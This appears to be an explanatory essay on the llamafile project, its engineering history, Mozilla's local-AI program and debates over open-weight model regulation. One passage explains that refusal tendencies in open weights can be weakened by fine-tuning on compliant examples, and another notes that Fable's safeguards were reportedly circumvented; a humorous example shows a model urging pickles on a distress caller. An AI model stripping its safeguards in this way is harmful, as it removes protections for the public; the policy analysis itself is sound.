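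llama.cpp has kept getting faster. In 2026 AMD connected its own mathematics library to the program and reported that prompt processing speed roughly doubled for ordinary models and rose up to 4.5 times for the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B. These are a manufacturer's results on a 128-core server processor, which few people have at home. Still, they show that the work of 2024 left plenty of room for improvement, and that its percentages are a poor guide to how llamafile and llama.cpp compare today.

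### tinyBLAS and the GPU problem

Tunney and her colleagues called their multiplication code tinyBLAS, after BLAS, a long-established standard for such routines. The name was first used for a GPU library. On Nvidia GPUs, llama.cpp relied on cuBLAS, a proprietary Nvidia library that could add about 500 megabytes to a program. Tunney asked her audience whether software could really count as open source if it spent most of its time in a "proprietary blob".

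TinyBLAS replaced it with open code small enough to include in llamafile. Mozilla credits two volunteers, ahgamut and mrdomino, with helping to create TinyBLAS. From version 0.4, Windows users with Nvidia GPUs needed only the graphics driver. They no longer had to install a compiler and Nvidia's toolkit, which had helped make GPU support awkward at launch. Version 0.5 made the driver sufficient for AMD GPUs on Windows too.

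At first, this convenience came with some loss of speed and accuracy. According to the notes for version 0.4, tinyBLAS generated text at 95% of cuBLAS's speed, but in January 2024 the project still recommended the manufacturers' toolkits for the best speed and accuracy. Version 0.7 fixed a difference in the results by using Kahan summation, which tracks the small rounding error in each addition and corrects for it in the next.

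### Mozilla's program for local AI

Mozilla funded this work as part of a wider plan. When llamafile launched, Tunney was listed as a member of the Mozilla Internet Ecosystem program, or MIECO. Llamafile then became the first project of Mozilla Builders, a program that sponsors open-source AI projects and sometimes helps develop them. At the World's Fair, Hood explained why Mozilla was involved, and Tunney covered the engineering.

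Hood also announced the second Builders project, Alex Garcia's sqlite-vec, which lets the database SQLite search for items with similar meanings. He imagined combining it with llamafile on a Raspberry Pi so that a model could answer questions about someone's private files without a network connection, but he did not demonstrate this. Mozilla was offering other developers up to $100,000 per project for open-source work on local AI. It would take no ownership in return, and applicants did not need a company.

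Much of the program was meant to make it easy to leave hosted models. Llamafile's server, inherited from llama.cpp, accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a developer can switch an existing application to a model on their own machine with little rewriting. Tunney began a faster replacement for the server, called Llamafiler. The first part she finished produces embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and are useful for searching documents. Mozilla reported that it ran three times as fast as llama.cpp's version. Another contributor, cjpais, created Whisperfile, which packages OpenAI's speech-recognition model the way llamafile packages language models.

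It is harder to tell how many people used any of this. By April 2024 llamafile was one of Mozilla's three most-favorited projects on GitHub, but people can favorite a project without running it. Support for it elsewhere is somewhat better evidence. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, let visitors search for llamafiles, and Kate Silverstein, a Mozilla engineer, added llamafile support to LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building AI applications.

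### Mozilla.ai takes over

Tunney was the project's lead developer throughout 2024, but others became more prominent in 2025. Mozilla lists six changes in version 0.9.3, including support for the Qwen3 and Phi-4 models, and none is by her. Such lists usually leave out changes a developer makes directly, so she may still have been contributing.

Late that year Mozilla.ai, a company that Mozilla had founded to work on trustworthy AI, took over the code. In its announcement, *llamafile Returns*, the company said that llamafile needed "refactoring and upgrades" to use newer features of llama.cpp. Mozilla.ai had already used the tool in its own experiments. It asked people why they had chosen llamafile and, if they had switched to something else, why.

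Llamafile was hard to keep current because it contained a heavily modified copy of a project that changed all the time. With each update, someone had to fit the modifications to the new code, and until then llamafile could not run the latest models. In 2024 Mozilla had said that keeping the two in step was "no small feat" and that it was lucky to have Tunney to do it.

Mozilla.ai reversed the approach for version 0.10.0, released in March 2026. *llamafile Reloaded* describes how the developers started from a current llama.cpp, built it with Cosmopolitan to run on several operating systems, then restored llamafile's own features one at a time. The new version could read images, let models call other programs, and serve as a local replacement for the hosted model behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. But some older features were missing, and the developers had tested Nvidia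 GPU support only on Linux. According to llamafile's release notes, version 0.10.1 added build scripts for GPU libraries on Windows and support for Vulkan, a standard that works with GPUs from several makers.

The rebuild also disconnected some of the fast processor code. Version 0.10.2 of llamafile restored the project's multiplication kernels for mixture-of-experts models on Intel and AMD processors, a change described in the release notes as a "partial fix". The same release corrected how llamafile counts processor cores on Apple computers, a problem similar to one Tunney had dealt with on Intel chips two years earlier. Optimizations like hers need maintenance because an update can stop the program from calling a fast kernel. The model may still give the right answers, and users will notice only that it has become slow.

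Updates came faster by the second half of 2026. *llamafile v0.10.5* brought in new versions of llama.cpp three times in two weeks, with an AI agent drafting the changes. This let llamafile run two models that older versions could not load. One of them, Ternary Bonsai 27B, restricts each weight to -1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits, so its 27 billion weights fit in about 6 gigabytes. The computer in the earlier example, whose memory supplies 50 gigabytes a second, could generate at most about 8 tokens a second with this model.

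The other model, Poolside's Laguna-S-2.1, has 118 billion weights but uses only 8 billion for each token. At 4.5 bits per weight, a personal computer would read about 4.5 gigabytes per token, little more than for a small model, so it can run the model at a useful speed. Mozilla.ai says a quantized copy fits in "consumer memory", but all 118 billion weights still have to be available. At the same 4.5 bits each, they take up about 66 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have.

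## What Tunney has argued about control of AI, acceleration and risk, 2023 to 2026

Tunney has made her case for local AI in a tutorial, a conference talk and two essays. She writes mostly about what her software does and seldom about policy, so this section draws her views on control of AI from passing remarks.

### A model that obeys its owner

In *Bash One-Liners for LLMs*, Tunney (2023) named the original LLaMA as her favorite chatbot. Meta had released it for research, without the later training that teaches a model to be polite and refuse some requests. She saw language models as "basically a database querying tool" and did not want one that argued with her commands.

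The tutorial explains two settings that control a model's output. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, and the program picks one. If the user sets the "temperature" to zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. The user can also supply a grammar, a set of rules for the output's format, and the program discards any token that would break the rules. Tunney used one that allowed only "yes" or "no", so that a script could rely on the answer. She warned that a grammar has to stay close to what the model would have written anyway. When she tried to make LLaVA write underscores, it produced nonsense.

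Another example, which she labeled as humorous, shows a drawback of obedience. She told a small model to steer every conversation toward buying pickles. When she then sent it a distress call from a boat in a gale, it recommended pickles. The model followed the instructions of whoever had set it up, and the person asking for help had no say in them.

Tunney called these models "clowns at math" and thought their code rarely held up to scrutiny. The comparison with a database was reasonable in 2023 but is less convincing now. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Anthropic now produces 80% of its code with its own AI assistant. A tool that can do that much work can also help its owner do more harm.

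### Big models on cheap memory

In *llamafile*, the 2024 talk in which she objected to Nvidia's "proprietary blob", Tunney also said she cared more about intelligence than speed. Intelligence takes bigger models, she said, and memory for ordinary processors was cheap. She had put 512 gigabytes in her workstation for the price of a graphics card. She said this let her run "all the frontier models coming out" if she was willing to wait a little longer. She can only have meant open-weight models, since only the companies had the weights of the leading hosted ones.

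She was also pleased that someone had run Mixtral 8x22B on a $350 processor. That price does not include memory, and the model's 141 billion weights take up about 79 gigabytes at 4.5 bits each.

The largest open-weight models have since reached about a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. Including the scales brings this closer to 4.5 bits per weight, or about 563 gigabytes. Tunney's 512 gigabytes of memory are about 550 by this count, because memory makers use a slightly larger gigabyte. The weights alone would just fit, leaving 50 gigabytes for the operating system and the conversation, but the weights and scales together would not. With mmap, the model could still start, but it would run very slowly. She could also choose a smaller format and accept less accurate answers.

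Her claim was therefore about right for 2024 and only just holds now. She overstated the case when she said running such models had become possible "for most consumers", because few people own a computer with nearly that much memory.

In that talk, it was Stephen Hood, not Tunney, who warned about monopoly. He reminded the audience how close one company and one product had come to controlling the early web, and saw the same danger in AI, as he had when llamafile launched. Mozilla's answer in both cases was open source. Tunney spoke about what individuals could do with hardware they already had or could afford.

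### Credit and the economy

Two months later, Tunney made her sharpest criticism of an AI company in *AI Training Shouldn't Erase Authorship*. She wrote that OpenAI believed its invention would dominate the entire economy and wanted to "take literally everything and reduce us all to talking animals". She described a future in which people live on the company's handouts while its computers interview them about their wishes, and asked who would disclose their needs to an adversary. Her account is a hostile reading of papers by OpenAI employees about new forms of democracy.

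Most of the essay is about credit. Tunney argued that programmers who give their code away lose the power to charge for it but get respect in return, which can lead to paid work, provided people know who wrote the code. Claude, Anthropic's model, could identify her as a political activist but could not name any of her software, although she assumed that developers had trained it on thousands of her files. She suspected that they treat authors' names as personal information and strip them out, which she compared to keeping the calculus textbooks but erasing Isaac Newton. She argued that people will share less knowledge if they get nothing for it, and pointed to the many website owners who had started telling AI companies' crawlers to stay away.

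Her point about incentives is serious, but the evidence about Claude is weak. News articles describe her activism explicitly, while her code carries only her name and a copyright line, so a model might fail to connect the two even if nobody had removed anything. She also says her license requires credit. The license requires her notice to appear in all copies of the code, but whether a model's weights count as a copy is a separate legal question.

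Running the model at home does not help with any of this. If a developer removes the names from the data before training, the llamafile will lack them too.

### "Total control"

In her May 2026 essay *Social Animus*, Tunney promised that llamafile gives "the strongest assurance of any AI platform" that its users will have "total control" and can depend on it to behave "precisely and predictably" forever. She reasoned that finished llamafiles do not change, and that people can rebuild old versions from source with tools that are themselves Actually Portable Executables. The old versions will therefore keep working even if Mozilla.ai makes mistakes in new ones.

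That gives people real control over which version they run, which users of hosted models do not have. But "predictably" is too strong. With the temperature at zero, a llamafile should give the same answer to the same prompt on the same machine, but its owner cannot infer from this how it will answer a new prompt, or find out by reading its billions of weights. Anyone who keeps a weights file and a working copy of llama.cpp has much the same assurance, though less conveniently.

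In the essay, Tunney also calls Prometheus "the first technologist", because he gave humanity fire that the gods did not think it deserved. Her next example is a film about poor students who learn calculus, pass an exam and then have to take it again because officials doubt their scores. She concludes that a group always suffers unfairly for gaining knowledge that others think it shouldn't have. The passage is about prejudice rather than releasing AI models to everyone, though it fits her case for local AI. It doesn't address the argument for restricting some models because of what anyone might do with them.

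### Effective accelerationism

She gives a more unusual reason for making models last in an undated text on her website, written in 2025 or later. She believes AI offers a chance to build "something better than the way we were made", and says she invented a file format to help language models "live a long time". She hopes people will be able to talk to old models in the future, much as they can now play old Apple II games on the Internet Archive.

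Language like this invites comparison with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology and AI developed faster. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Guillaume Verdon announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Its main opponents are effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible, and the field of AI safety. E/acc's founders say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare but do not want fear to guide technology.

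In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders argue that the universe favors matter that gets better at capturing energy and using it up. Life does this, intelligence does it better, and capitalism is a larger form of intelligence because it moves resources to whoever can use them. Central control, they say, reduces the variety that such a system needs to adapt, so society should use markets to find out what AI is good for. They have "no particular allegiance" to biological life. One reader objected that a doctor could use the same reasoning to leave a cancer patient untreated, since the "will of the universe" is for her body to feed other living things. This is a good objection, because a tendency in nature does not give people a reason to help it along.

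Tunney sounds most like this at the end of her 2024 essay, where she wrote that no group was doing more than AI scientists to "elevate the universe to a higher state of complexity", and concluded, "If AI makes a better world possible, we must build it." Earlier in the essay she described her work as giving life to "a new kind of child", a very different description from the database tool of 2023.

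Tunney also differs from e/acc's founders. Her conclusion depends on AI making the world better, whereas they start from physics. They trust competition, while she fears that one competitor will take everything, and she wants the people whose work trained the models to be known by name. She builds files that should run unchanged for decades, though the founders think trying to keep civilization as it is will lead to failure. Her interest in superintelligence dates back to at least 2014, eight years before e/acc had a name.

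These texts share themes with e/acc, but none of them mentions it, and they don't show that Tunney supports it. They also don't discuss human extinction, alignment research or the licensing of AI models, but that doesn't mean Tunney thinks the risks are small. The closest she comes to discussing regulation is a complaint that privacy policy is stuck in the 1990s and encourages companies to erase people like her from their data.

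### When a hosted model disappears

Hood's worry about depending on a few companies soon had an example, although a government caused people to lose access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

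The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that this could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models shared it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export, which the department has the power to control.

Fable was back by mid-July, when the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the government's supposedly voluntary testing of new models a "licensing system in disguise". The liberal Center for American Progress also called it voluntary "in name only". The rules were still secret in October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* that outsiders could not tell which models they covered.

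A business that relied on a llamafile would not have been affected on 12 June. But it would not have been running Fable, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay, puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best hosted ones. A local model is good protection against losing access, but people who need the most capable model still have to use one hosted by a company.

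### When nobody can take a model back

The June order would have been useless against a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Anyone can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely, and licenses that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce.

The safeguards are also easy to remove. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Someone who has those weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on new examples. If the examples show it complying with dangerous requests, the tendency to refuse weakens. Özcan and colleagues say this takes little money or effort, and that users can do it by accident while training a model for something harmless. The company behind a hosted model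 can also check requests with separate software and close users' accounts, but nobody does this for a model on a private computer.

The main reply was a technology industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Willison says 235 companies signed. Mozilla was one of them. The letter admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still argues against a ban, because attackers will have advanced AI anyway and defenders need equally good models. It adds that closed models can also leak or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

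This argument is strongest for cyberattacks, since a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find and fix a flaw first. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen does not give everyone else a vaccine. Many of the signers also sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models. Anthropic did not sign. In its own statement, it warned about both kinds of attack but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

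Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, tiered release, in which developers may open a model only as far as tests show that its risks are manageable. This might affect Tunney's users less than they would expect. Some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in 2025 were about 400 times as large as others, and the proposal is aimed at the most advanced models. A 7B model that runs on a laptop would probably stay available, but one that needs a 512-gigabyte workstation might not. Size is only a rough guide, though, and small models keep improving. Someone would also have to judge the tests, and a company and a government can disagree badly about whether a model is safe, as they did over Fable.

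An Astral Codex Ten essay suggests waiting. It accepts that open weights let criminals retrain a model to hack "all day long", but expects the first serious attacks to be limited and to frighten governments into acting before anything worse happens. It concedes that bioterrorism may be an exception, because such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small one to serve as a warning.

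A second weakness is that a ban would stop new releases but leave the copies people already have. Llamafile adds to this problem because Tunney designed it to keep models working for decades, which protects users from a company but also makes a dangerous model harder to recall. Waiting is therefore safe only if the first models to cause real harm are not very dangerous, or if better defenses soon make them harmless.

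In the United States, even rules for future releases could face legal challenges. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI. It is not settled whether weights count as speech, so Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include speech protections. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right points.

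### Who trains the weights?

People who run AI locally still depend on developers in another way. They can run a model and adapt it to their needs, but Özcan and colleagues note that they cannot recreate it without the training code and data, which developers often withhold. Most could not afford the training anyway. Astral Codex Ten finds this reassuring because downloading a model does not make someone a rival to the leading labs, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants independence from those labs.

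It also weakens Hood's comparison with the web. Mozilla could build its own browser, with volunteers contributing code, but llamafile has always run models that other organizations trained. Tunney's favorite chatbot existed because Meta had paid to make it and chosen to let researchers have it. If companies stopped publishing weights, existing llamafiles would still work but would fall further behind newer models each year. Her software lets people control how they use a model, but the model's developer still decides what it learns and whether to release it.

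### The petition, Curtis Yarvin and democracy

Tunney's critics also question whether she believes in spreading power at all. In 2014 she petitioned for the technology industry to take over the federal administration. She has also said that she used to enjoy the blog of Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. The New Atlantis summarizes his view as the belief that liberal democracy is turning into an all-powerful bureaucratic oligarchy and that the solution is a return to monarchy. The critics can fairly say that Tunney is an odd person to trust on the dangers of a few companies controlling AI, since she once wanted a technology executive to run the country.

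She replies in the undated text that she read the blog twelve years earlier. She also had dinner with Yarvin and liked it. She argues that critics who say she hates democracy overlook that llamafile's "stated purpose" was to democratize AI, and she says she could not have done the work so well without believing in it. As evidence of llamafile's effect, she cites a 2025 report by the security company Wiz, which she says found it in use at 32% of organizations.

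This does not really answer the charge, because "democratize" has two meanings. When Hood told the 2024 audience that llamafile's goal was "democratizing access to AI", he meant getting it to more people. Yarvin's argument is about who should govern, and a person could want everyone to have AI while doubting that everyone should vote. The Wiz figure covers use by organizations, so it is weak evidence that power is moving to individuals. But enjoying a blog and a dinner does not prove Tunney agreed with Yarvin.

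The petition is harder to reconcile with her later work. She may have changed her mind, and her essays since 2023 do not repeat the proposal. But she still does not seem to object to large companies as such. In 2014 she called Google benevolent, and in her 2024 essay she praised it as a great company because its search engine sent visitors to the people who had shared their knowledge. In 2025 she returned to Google to work on the chips behind Gemini, a hosted model. She objects to OpenAI because it takes people's work and, in her view, gives them nothing back.

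That makes her more consistent than her critics allow, but it is not an argument for local AI, because a more generous company would also solve the problem of a selfish one. The stronger reason to keep a model on one's own computer is that a company may be unable to provide it even if it wants to. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable when the government first asked, but later had to.
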